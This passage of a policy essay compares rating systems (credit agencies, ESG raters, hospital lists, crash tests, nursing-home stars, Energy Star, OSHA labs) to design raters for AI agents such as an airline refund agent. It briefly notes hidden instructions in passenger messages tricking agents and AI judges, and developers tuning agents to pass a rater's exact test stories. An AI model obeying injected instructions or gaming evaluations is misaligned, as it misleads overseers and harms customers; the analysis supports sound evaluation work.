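| Agency | US, share of outstanding ratings, end of 2023 | UK market share, 2024 |
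|---|---|---|
| S&P | 49.96% | 34.87% |
| Moody's | 31.73% | 28.41% |
| Fitch | 12.46% | 28.35% |
| All others | 5.85% | 8.37% |

The American total somewhat overstates the concentration, because 77% of the ratings are for government securities, where the three have almost the entire market. They have about 79% of the rest. Specialists can do well. A.M. Best, for example, has more ratings of insurance companies than any of the three.

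The EU encourages issuers to hire smaller credit rating agencies but doesn't require it. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies should consider one with less than 10% of the market and must document its decision if it doesn't hire one, according to Regulation Tomorrow. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) nonetheless reports that the three largest agencies' combined share had been above 90% for years.

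Recognition alone doesn't bring customers, because private rules can be as restrictive as public ones. According to the newsletter Open Banker, the Californian pension fund CalPERS accepts only the three largest agencies' ratings in several investment programmes. Sinclair, a political scientist who criticizes the regulatory-licence argument, points out that the agencies' authority survived the reforms. Habit and reputation evidently matter too. But the reforms didn't fully test Partnoy's argument, because they left state insurance rules and many private contracts in place.

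Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, faced two regulatory barriers in one week of March 2026. It had applied to regain the right to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, and the SEC questioned whether it had the money and managers to produce ratings with integrity (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). The SEC also refused to exempt it from a rule against rating any client that provides 10% or more of its revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). The rule protects independence, but large agencies can follow it more easily.

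Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association. These ratings have great legal value, but the public can't see them. Critics say they are too generous, which is disputed. The *Financial Times* articles collected in *ESMA public response annex* (2026) include a rating agency's rebuttal, and the publisher of one study central to the dispute withdrew it. If the critics are right, new agencies have been competing partly by making favourable regulatory treatment easier to get, and more competition would not solve the problem.

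### What a grade could unlock for an AI agent

Lawmakers could attach several kinds of benefits to an AI agent's grade. Some American state bills already link outside assessment to protection from lawsuits.

| Benefit of a good grade | What it is worth | How a wrong grade might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | The damages avoided | Through lawsuits, which the shield discourages |
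| Preference in government purchasing | The profit on the contracts | The government office sees how the agent performs |
| Permission to release | All the revenue from the product | Through harm after release |

A liability shield is risky because it weakens a check on the rater as well as on the operator. If a passenger can't sue over the refund agent, no court will examine the logs and discover that the B grade was undeserved. A weaker shield would let the airline use the grade as evidence of reasonable care, which the passenger could rebut with the logs. The airline would then gain less from a false grade, and a bad rater would be more likely to get caught.

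Purchasing preferences seem safer, because the buyer uses the product and can drop a rater whose grades prove unreliable. The main danger is a list of accepted raters that nobody updates, as with the pension funds. A government office could avoid this by accepting any rater that meets published standards and checking a sample of its grades against the logs.

Permission to release a frontier model is the hardest case. A one-month delay could cost a developer far more than any rater's yearly revenue, so the benefit of approval is probably well above the level at which a rater in the theoretical model stops investigating. Harm from a wrongly approved frontier model might also appear too late to discipline the rater. A regulator that needs private expertise here should at least assign and pay the evaluator, arrange a second examination, and make the final decision itself.

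### Pass marks and sliding scales

A legal threshold makes a rating's value depend on whether it reaches the threshold. Suppose the airline gets its $1 million saving only if its agent scores at least 70 out of 100. If an accurate score would be 68, two extra points are worth $1 million, whether they come from a better agent or a more generous rater. An airline whose agent already scores 85 has no legal reason to improve it. If an insurer instead uses the score as information and cuts the premium by $10,000 for each point, two extra points are worth $20,000 to either airline. Cheating then pays much less, and both airlines still gain from improving their agents.

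Finer legal categories bring some of the same advantage, but they don't stop firms from looking for favourable ratings. In 2021 American insurance regulators replaced six broad categories of capital charge for bonds with a more detailed scale. The insurers that the new scale hurt most then bought more privately rated debt. S&P Global reports that the US Treasury and state insurance commissioners agreed in 2026 to keep discussing capital requirements and private ratings.

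Using ratings only as information also has a weakness, because the people who read a rating may not be the people at risk. An airline's insurer has little reason to care about wrongly refused passengers, and a frontier developer's customers may not care whether its model helps a stranger build a weapon. Some of these harms need a legal limit. For an agent that handles refunds, the limit could apply to a figure calculated from the logs, such as the share of payments made without valid permission, instead of a rater's overall grade. An auditor could check that share, and raters' disagreements about everything else would not determine whether the airline had broken the law.

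## Whether competing ratings add information

Honest raters who read the same logs may disagree about the airline's refund agent, even if nobody picks a rater to get a better grade and no law rewards a good one. Their disagreement could reflect useful differences in priorities, or it could be noise. Raters who agree may still be wrong, because they may all have missed the same fault.

### What raters count, measure and weigh

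Raters can differ in scope, weight or measurement. Scope is what they count, so a rater that includes refusals of bereaved passengers will grade the agent differently from one that looks only at payments. Weight is how much each item matters in the final grade. If two raters both count refusals, these may make up half of one rater's grade and a tenth of the other's.

Measurement is how a rater turns an item into a number. Suppose one airline's agent made 20 improper payments of $50 each in a month, and another's made four of $400 each. Two raters that both read complete logs correctly can still disagree, because one that counts payments will prefer the second airline and one that adds up the losses ($1,000 against $1,600) will prefer the first.

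Sustainability ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, give an idea of how much each reason contributes. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation) ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in one rater's top tenth could be below average for another. Investors pay for these ratings, so companies shopping for a favorable rater can't explain the differences. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99, though Berg and colleagues calculated that figure by converting letter grades to whole numbers in data published in 1998.

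To find the reasons for the disagreement, they collected all 709 indicators behind the sustainability ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced the rater's published scores. The difference *D* between two raters' scores for a company then splits into three parts:

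*D* = *S* + *M* + *W*.

The scope part, *S*, comes from categories that only one of the two raters covers. The measurement part, *M*, is the difference in the shared categories when both raters' scores get the same weights. The weight part, *W*, is the rest. Each part's share of the disagreement is its covariance with *D* across all the companies, divided by the variance of *D*, so the shares add up to 100%.

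| Reason | Example for the refund agent | Share of disagreement in sustainability ratings | Would a common log schema reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Counting improper payments or adding up the dollars | 56% | Partly, by giving every rater the same facts |
| Scope | Including refusals or leaving them out | 38% | Only where a rater lacked the data |
| Weight | Letting refusals decide half the grade or a tenth | 6% | No |

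The relative importance of measurement and scope depends on the method. Sorting indicators into categories takes judgement, and under a second statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight mattered little under either method.

These results fit poorly with the split design, which is meant to let raters with the same facts express different priorities. Priorities affect scope and weight, which together accounted for less than half of the disagreement under the main method. Some of the rest concerned plain facts, such as whether the same person was chair and chief executive. Anyone can look that up, yet raters' data on it correlated at only 0.59.

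Raters' general impressions of a company also affected its category scores. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in others, and this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialize in companies rather than topics. A rater of AI agents could guard against this effect by having different people, or separate runs of an AI judge, grade payments and refusals without seeing each other's results.

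### More disclosure, more disagreement

Berg and colleagues say credit ratings agree much more closely because agencies are all predicting whether a borrower will default, and because financial reporting standards have had a century to mature. A log schema would supply a common standard but not a defined outcome to predict. Credit ratings can also agree and still be wrong, as the matching AAA ratings before 2008 showed.

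Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that sustainability raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They used three large raters' scores for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and the pattern held even when they compared each company only with itself over time. In credit ratings and stock analysts' forecasts, by contrast, disclosure usually reduces disagreement. When a country or stock exchange made sustainability disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies also tended to rise compared with other companies. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because companies that choose to disclose are harder to judge.

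The proposed explanation is that when a company discloses nothing, raters agree because they guess using similar rules of thumb. For example, they give a bad mark if most of the industry reports an item and an average mark if hardly anyone does. Once the company publishes its injury rate, each rater has to decide whether the rate is good or bad, and some may prefer another measure of safety.

Fuller logs could also make raters disagree more, even though each would know more. If the airline's log held only the amount and a note that no document was on file, every rater would probably mark the $400 refund as a breach. With the full conversation, one rater might be impressed that the passenger named the hospital and the date, while another might notice that the agent never asked for proof.

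More disagreement doesn't have to mean worse ratings, and Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi take no position on whether the disagreement is undesirable. It would be hard to check whether the ratings became more accurate, because there is no agreed measure of corporate virtue to compare them with.

They attribute the disagreement to a lack of shared norms. Their result came mainly from environmental and social items, and they argue that investors largely agree on what good governance looks like. But Berg and colleagues found that ratings correlated least on governance, at 0.30 on average, compared with 0.53 on environmental matters. Either investors agree less about governance than they argue, or raters can share norms and still measure governance very differently.

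The companies in these studies disclosed more, but not in one format. Competing reporting standards, many of them voluntary, left them free to choose what to report and how. There is some evidence that raters disagree more when companies' reports differ more from one another, so a common format might help even if more information doesn't. A schema would have removed much of the guesswork and the disputes about who chairs the board, but raters would still have had to choose whether to judge working conditions by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits.

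One pair of ratings suggests that when raters share evidence, more of their disagreement is about scope, or what to count. MSCI had bought the rater KLD, and the two firms' ratings probably drew on very similar data. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between them, and measurement for only 17%. MSCI's scope was unusual compared with every other rater's, but measurement accounted for 30% to 52% of the disagreement in MSCI's other pairings. These are shares of the disagreement, so they don't show that MSCI's and KLD's ratings were closer overall.

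An EU regulation adopted in 2024, and due to apply from July 2026, requires sustainability raters to get authorization from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, to disclose their methods and to manage conflicts of interest. It does not prescribe the methods. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance factors in a single score must disclose their weights. By Berg and colleagues' figures, the weights explain the least of the disagreement between raters, so the disclosures about measurement should be more useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing the ratings themselves, arguing that it would fix an imperfect measure in place and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

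### Four lists of the best hospitals

American hospital ratings show what disagreement looks like to the public. In 2015 John Matthew Austin and colleagues published a comparison of four national systems, run by U.S. News & World Report, Consumer Reports, the company Healthgrades and the non-profit Leapfrog Group. It covered ratings from mid-2012 to mid-2013, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?*

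According to NEJM Journal Watch, 844 hospitals were high performers in at least one of four rating systems. Of these, 85 were high performers in two systems, three in three systems, and none in all four. Agreement on low performers was no better. Three of the systems identified them, but no hospital was on all three lists and only 15 were on two.

The lists overlap little partly because Healthgrades names only 100 hospitals, which limits its overlap with longer lists, and because each system had its own rules about which hospitals qualified. But even among the 83 hospitals that all four systems rated, none was a high performer in all four or a low performer in all four, according to The Hospitalist.

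The systems disagreed mainly because they measured different things. AHRQ PSNet's *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion* (2015), a summary from a US health agency, notes that each system had its own emphasis and quality measures. U.S. News favoured major teaching hospitals, whereas Consumer Reports favoured small hospitals. A patient with a rare cancer and one who needs a routine knee operation might reasonably want different lists, but few patients know which list suits them. The American Hospital Association (2015) quotes the researchers' view that the differences "are likely unclear to most stakeholders". Raters of AI agents could avoid some of this confusion by giving their ratings narrower names. A rater that mainly tests whether fraudsters can persuade an agent to make a payment should call its result a fraud-resistance grade.

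### Ten raters can be worth fewer than two

When raters disagree, readers at least know to look further. If ten raters all give the refund agent an A, most readers will feel much surer of that grade than if only one did. How much surer they should be depends on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a formula from survey sampling. Let each of *n* raters miss a fault with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two raters' misses. The variance of the proportion of raters who miss the fault is

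*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For *m* independent raters, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, ten raters provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Hiring more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent raters, *m*, cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

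Correlation also makes it more likely that every rater misses the same fault. If two raters each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same 1% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%.

Whether a larger panel would catch the rest depends on why raters miss the same faults. Suppose each rater misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between raters' misses. If the correlation arises because no rater can catch some faults, a panel of nine still misses 4.6% of faults. The panel might miss only 0.9% if faults instead vary in difficulty. Results from pairs of raters fit both explanations equally well, so researchers would have to test panels of three or more to tell which is right.

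Raters that use the same AI model to read logs are likely to miss the same faults. If a passenger's message contains a hidden instruction that tricks the refund agent, the same words may trick a judge built on the same model. Language models also tend to give higher ratings to text they would have written, so the judge may accept the agent's explanations too easily. Ghanem and Al-Bander's highest grade for this kind of independence requires models from several vendors, and ordinary programs for checks that need no judgement, such as matching payments to approvals.

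Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Raters who interpret one vague airline policy could have the same problem.

Missing records are an even worse problem. If the log omits an improper refund, ten raters that rely only on the log are no more likely to detect it than one, whatever the log's evidence grade. A rater that also collected passengers' complaints, or used test customers who made up a bereavement, would add more information than another rater with the same logs.

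### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Ghanem and Al-Bander worked back from a rounded result to get the correlation of 0.44. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the study they drew on, measured an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

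The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

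Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. People also share errors, but less often. The corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Kohli's panel included some old models, such as GPT-4o, but newer ones are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Ten much weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, so their votes were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

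A panel that mixed strong and weak judges was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often than the strong judges, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%. Independence is therefore valuable only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much, and a legislature shouldn't admit poor raters just because they make unusual mistakes.

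Using models from different developers may not make errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found more correlation among their most accurate judges, but the correlation was almost the same for models from different developers (0.42) as for models from the same developer (0.40). Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that both erred in the same places. One possible cause is that the rubrics relied on unstated conventions. If so, clearer rubrics would help more than different judges.

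All these tests used short texts, and judges' errors might be either more or less correlated on long agent logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the application to audits as a hypothesis. Raters could measure this correlation by grading a shared set of logs with known faults, and publish the result alongside their grades.

### What to do with several grades

Disagreement between raters helps readers who can see the reason for it and know which rater shares their priorities. If an insurers' rater marks the refund agent down for paying without proof and a passengers' rater praises it for kindness, both grades are useful. If two raters apply the same definition of an improper payment to the same log and one counts 12 while the other counts 19, at least one has made a mistake. An outsider can tell these cases apart only if raters publish their definitions and counts.

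Berg and colleagues warn that companies may invest too little in improvement when raters send mixed signals about what they value. An airline that expects any change to raise one rater's grade and lower another's may leave its agent unchanged, or tune it for the rater whose grades its insurer reads.

Averaging the grades reduces noise, but less so when the raters' errors are correlated. If each of ten raters' scores has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 3.2 points when the errors are independent and 7.4 when their correlation is 0.5. Weighted averages can do better by giving less weight to raters that duplicate one another, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives ways to calculate the weights. Kohli tried two older methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and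 independent judges. Newer methods might do better because those two don't model the dependence between judges, but no average can recover a fault that every rater missed.

Averaging ratings works badly when raters have different priorities. In an invented example, the insurers' rater gives payment control 80% of the weight, and the passengers' rater gives it 20%.

| | Airline X | Airline Y |
|---|---|---|
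| Payment control | 90 | 60 |
| Treatment of bereaved passengers | 30 | 60 |
| Insurers' rater | 78 | 60 |
| Passengers' rater | 42 | 60 |
| Average of the two raters | 60 | 60 |

An insurer should prefer airline X and a bereaved passenger should prefer airline Y, but the average makes the two look identical.

Publishing the sub-scores in the first two rows avoids this, because readers can apply their own weights. But sub-scores can be less reliable than totals. In the sustainability ratings, raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for environmental performance as a whole. One likely reason is that errors in different categories partly cancel out in a total. A score of 30 for the treatment of bereaved passengers might therefore depend heavily on the rater's method. A count would be easier to check. If a rater reports that the agent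 refused 35 of 50 requests that met the bereavement policy, anyone with access to the logs can repeat the count.

Raters might still divide their sub-scores in ways that nobody can compare. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators require sustainability raters to map their data to a common set of categories but let them choose their own methods. A similar rule could require raters of refund agents to report under a few fixed headings, such as improper payments, wrongful refusals and leaks of personal data. A rater that doesn't examine refusals would have to leave that heading blank, so readers would at least see the difference in scope.

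Most passengers won't study these ratings before they book a flight. NEJM Journal Watch's commentator doubted that ordinary patients would appreciate the small print of hospital ratings, and refund agents matter much less to most people than hospitals do. Insurers, journalists and travel sites would be the main readers of sub-scores. A travel site could use them to warn a customer flying to visit a dying relative that the cheapest airline's agent usually refuses bereavement refunds.

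## Government scores and private product tests compared

A travel site choosing among several raters might well prefer a single score from a regulator for each airline's refund agent. American agencies have scored cars and nursing homes this way for years, and private testers have worked alongside agencies or under their rules.

### What a single official examiner can do

An airline can't go elsewhere for a better grade if only one authority gives grades. The authority also loses no fees when it gives a low grade, so it has no commercial reason to favor anyone.

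The law can also let a government authority's inspectors look beyond the logs by entering offices, demanding documents and questioning staff. The company that certified PIP's breast implants never read the purchase records that would have exposed the fraud, but a government inspector could have insisted on seeing them.

A single method also makes results comparable. Without one, AI developers have reported figures that are hard to compare. On a popular coding test of 500 tasks, Anthropic reported results for 489 tasks with one model and all 500 with the next, while OpenAI used 477. The companies also averaged over different numbers of attempts. Competing raters could cause similar confusion, as the four hospital ratings did.

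Secrecy matters more for frontier models than for refund agents. If a model helps a tester design a toxin, the test log contains that help. Ten raters would each hold a copy of the log, whereas a government laboratory could keep a single copy, restrict it to staff with security clearances and publish only the grade. A legislative committee with the same clearances could check the grade in private.

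Companies can also make an authority defend its decisions. The Department of Energy ordered LG Electronics to remove the Energy Star efficiency label from some refrigerators by January 2010, and the two sides disputed the test method in federal court, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. An airline that dislikes a private rater's grade has fewer ways to challenge it. Voters can also press their representatives to change an official method, for example if they think an agent should lose more points for refusing bereaved passengers.

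A flaw in the official method affects every grade, and perhaps nobody outside the authority has the evidence to expose it. The authority must also choose a single weight for wrongful refusals, although insurers and passengers have good reasons to want different weights.

### Two crash ratings for the same car

American car buyers can consult both government and private crash ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, has crashed new cars to inform buyers since the late 1970s and has awarded stars since the 1994 model year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private organization, has published frontal crash ratings since 1995.

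| | NHTSA | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Car insurers |
| How it adopts a test | Proposes it publicly and considers comments | Decides for itself, based on crash research |
| Main frontal test before 2012 | Full width of the car, rigid barrier, 35 mph | 40% of the width, deformable barrier, 40 mph |
| Scale | One to five stars | Poor, marginal, acceptable or good |

Both bodies can buy cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't prevent a test by refusing to cooperate. Both also use crash dummies built to federal specifications, so they share a public measuring instrument, but each decides how to use it. This is the closest product testing comes to the split design.

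Carmakers learned to pass both sets of tests. By the mid-2000s nearly every new car got four or five stars in NHTSA's frontal test, and the agency made its ratings harder from the 2011 model year. Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, says in Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash Test* that most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" both NHTSA's frontal test and the insurers' older one. He also points out, in AutoInformed's *IIHS Slams Luxury Cars over Frontal Crash Protection Results*, that more than 10,000 people a year were still dying in frontal crashes.

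IIHS found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously hurt or killed people in the front seats were small-overlap crashes, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits something, such as a tree. The impact largely misses the crush zone, the part of the front that folds up to absorb energy, and can push the wheel back into the footwell. In August 2012 IIHS published results from a test that reproduces this type of crash, in which a quarter of the front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. IIHS was the first organization outside the car industry, in the United States or Europe, to use such a test to inform consumers.

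Of the 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars in the first round, only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 earned a good rating. Insurance Journal (2012) lists one as acceptable, four as marginal and four as poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. IIHS chose these cars, rather than a random sample, because expensive models tend to get new safety features first. The Los Angeles Times' *Many cars flunk new type of crash test* reported IIHS's warning that most other cars probably wouldn't do well either.

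### Do the ratings predict deaths?

Studies suggest that both bodies' tests predict how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. NHTSA researchers reported in 1994 that in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, with both drivers wearing seat belts, the driver of the car with the better test result was 20% to 25% less likely to die. IIHS researchers later found that drivers of cars rated good in the institute's older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

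These figures can't show which body has the better test, because they cover different cars, years and kinds of crash. Each body also evaluated its own ratings. Even a rating that predicts deaths well does little to help buyers choose once nearly every car on sale has the top grade.

For the small-overlap test, IIHS has reported a much smaller difference in deaths from frontal crashes between cars rated good and cars rated poor, a little over a tenth. That is about what one would expect, because a new test can expose a serious weakness that accounts for only part of the overall risk. If small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths, a design that halves the risk in those crashes prevents only an eighth of the total.

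Carmakers responded to the 2012 test by strengthening their cars, but some strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year.

An airline's developer could similarly train its refund agent to resist the exact stories a rater's test customers tell. The agent might then reject every claim based on an invented bereavement but still pay a real fraudster who claims to have missed a flight because of surgery. This failure would show up sooner in logs from ordinary service than in a repeat of the same test.

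### Nursing homes that reported their own quality

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The rating starts with an on-site inspection. Under the original system, homes reported their own staffing and quality-of-care measures, which could raise or lower the rating by up to two stars.

Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016), by Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, follows one nursing home through a year. In January inspectors gave it three stars, but its one-star staffing lowered its overall rating to two. In April its quality measures also fell to one star, which lowered the overall rating to one. By July a better inspection and slightly better self-reported scores had raised the overall rating to four. Self-reported scores could also add two stars to a rating, so an average home with three stars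 from inspectors could reach five.

Nursing homes had good reason to exaggerate their quality. Brookings cites research in which one-star homes' market share fell by 8% after the ratings appeared, while five-star homes' share rose by more than 6%. Medicare had no auditing system to catch exaggeration.

Han and colleagues found strong evidence that some nursing homes had inflated their reports. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they compared ratings from 2009 to 2013 with financial records and patients' complaints for 1,219 homes in California. Homes that stood to earn more from a higher rating were more likely to gain stars through self-reporting. The self-reported measures had little connection with what inspectors found, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that these homes hired more nurses because higher ratings were profitable.

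Complaints are stronger evidence of inflation. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* (2017) reports that homes with the same inspection rating drew similar numbers of complaints, while homes with the same overall rating varied a lot. If the self-reports had contained much real information about care, adding them should have made the rating a better guide to complaints, but it made the rating a worse one. However, complaints are an imperfect measure of quality, since some residents have no relative to complain for them. According to McKnight's, the researchers used models to estimate that between 6% and 12.5% of homes were likely inflators, so most homes were probably honest.

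In April 2018 Medicare began calculating staffing ratings from payroll records. About seven in ten nursing homes had lower staffing under the new method than under the old one. In July, 1,387 of 15,616 homes, or about 9%, got one star for staffing, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. They had gone without a registered nurse on too many days, supplied data that Medicare couldn't verify, or supplied no data.

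A payroll record is harder to fake than a number on a form because the nursing home also uses it to pay staff and calculate tax. It resembles the payment company's record of an airline's refunds, except that the home submits the payroll record itself. Medicare also gave its lowest staffing rating to homes with missing or unverifiable records. This gives an understaffed home no reason to withhold its records, as it might if those cases were called undecidable, which is how a strict checker would treat them.

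Medicare could make all these changes without bringing in a new rater. Its method had always been able to distinguish well-staffed nursing homes from badly staffed ones, but the homes had been reporting unreliable numbers. Private raters using the same numbers would have made the same mistakes.

### Competing laboratories under one rule

Government can also set the rule and let private laboratories do the testing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent testing of many products used at work, such as electrical equipment. Until 1988, its rules contained 23 provisions stating or implying that only Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual could do this testing.

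A Baltimore laboratory called MET sued. OSHA settled in 1983 by agreeing to work on a rule that would open the market, and it proposed one the next year. MET sued again, and in December 1987 a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish, according to the Federal Register (1988). OSHA had issued a procedure for accrediting laboratories in 1973 but had never put it into practice. In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* quotes OSHA's later admission that cost was part of the reason, and that the agency had in effect created an "equipment testing duopoly".

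Under the 1988 rule, any laboratory can apply for recognition. To qualify, it must have the skill and equipment to run the tests, inspect factories after certifying their products, handle complaints properly, and be completely independent of the firms that make, sell or use the products. Recognition lasts five years and covers only named test standards. By January 2020 there were 19 recognized laboratories, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), published by Intertek, which is one of them.

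OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that manufacturers choose a laboratory and ask for quotes on price and time. The system has several safeguards against manufacturers shopping for a lenient tester. OSHA audits each laboratory on site every year. The laboratories typically inspect each factory two to four times a year to check that its products still match the one they tested. They also have far less discretion than a rater of AI agents would, because a published standard specifies what a cable must withstand, and two laboratories that disagree about a cable can repeat the test.

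It is unclear whether competition lowered the quality of testing. OSHA states in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) that it had received no evidence against its view that the programme protects workers well. That is weak support, because nobody seems to have measured the effect of moving from two testers to many.

The same document explains why OSHA refused to let manufacturers certify their own products. The European Commission had asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations. Europe accepted them for many electrical products and did most of its checks after the products went on sale. OSHA pointed to two European surveys. In the first, 162 of 226 portable lamps failed at least one technical requirement, and 74 had serious hazards. In the second, only one in six extension cords met all the requirements, and about 58% were unsafe enough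 to justify a ban or recall.

The European authorities had picked lamps and cords partly because these products were known to cause trouble, so the failure rates don't apply to electrical goods in general. OSHA also compared workplace injuries in 2005. Equipment-related electrical injuries kept 0.46 American workers per 100,000 off work for three days or more, against 0.87 in Europe. OSHA conceded that the two figures used different definitions and didn't isolate faulty products. People on both sides agreed that no data properly compared the two systems. The surveys show that many dangerous products can reach shops when the first outside check comes after the sale.

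UL publishes some of the test standards and also competes with other laboratories to test products against them. A company that helped write a log schema and then sold ratings based on it would have a similar advantage, because it could propose fields that its own software already handled well.

### The alarm clock that ran on petrol

The Energy Star label shows American shoppers that a product uses less energy than most. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the programme in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009 more than 40,000 models had qualified. The label helped determine which products were eligible for rebates, and federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried it or a similar federal designation.

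For most types of product, manufacturers reported their own figures. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO tested the system with four fake companies, which had websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones but no factories. All four became official partners within two weeks. They then submitted 20 products that didn't exist, and the programme certified 15 of them.

One fake product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read its description on the online form, because the energy figures were plausible. Another was a room air cleaner, pictured on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor got its certificate within 30 minutes. Real businesses contacted the fake companies to place orders.

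The programme rejected only two products, a light bulb and a ventilating fan. Both belonged to categories that required approval from a designated outside body, and officials found that the approval was missing. The air cleaner needed proof that it had met a UL safety standard. GAO left that part of the form blank, and when officials asked about it, they accepted an email claiming that the product met the standard. Requiring an outside test therefore helped only when officials confirmed that the test had been done.

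Officials argued that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter cheats. GAO replied that some of the forms didn't mention the law, and that the forms GAO had used cited the wrong part of the legal code.

The agencies had planned stricter checks before GAO published its report. Since January 2011, manufacturers have had to get certification from a recognized outside body before they use the label, according to a later GAO report. There are now more than 20 such bodies and over 500 recognized laboratories, Energy Star reports. The certification bodies also retest at least 10% of the models. In 2023 they retested more than 1,200 products and disqualified 74, so about 94% passed.

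This result is much better than GAO's, which included the certification of a petrol-powered clock, but the two aren't directly comparable. GAO tested how easily a fraudulent product could get certified, whereas the retests measure how many real products meet their claims. The bodies that earn money from certifying products also run the retests, so they benefit from a low failure rate. As a partial check, the Department of Energy has run its own tests of some products. Part-way through one early round, 16% of refrigerators, 18% of clothes washers and 29% of room air conditioners had failed a first test, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Energy Star failings*. The department planned to buy more units of the failed models and test them again, though manufacturers could withdraw their models from this second round.

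Retesting also helped the EPA find where the problems were. Light bulbs failed unusually often, and many brands sold bulbs from the same few factories. From 2013 the EPA required brands that used a factory with a bad record to monitor quality more closely and undergo more tests. Energy Star reports that failures among compact fluorescent bulbs then fell meaningfully. Raters of AI agents could trace problems to shared suppliers in the same way. If several airlines' agents leak personal data and all use one company's software, the rater should examine that software before grading the next airline that uses it.

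### A tester that works for users

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys the products it tests and gets most of its income from members and subscribers. It is now working with Stanford University on Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents that act for consumers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans for a neutral service that would rate how well an agent performs and how far it meets legal duties such as care and loyalty to its user.

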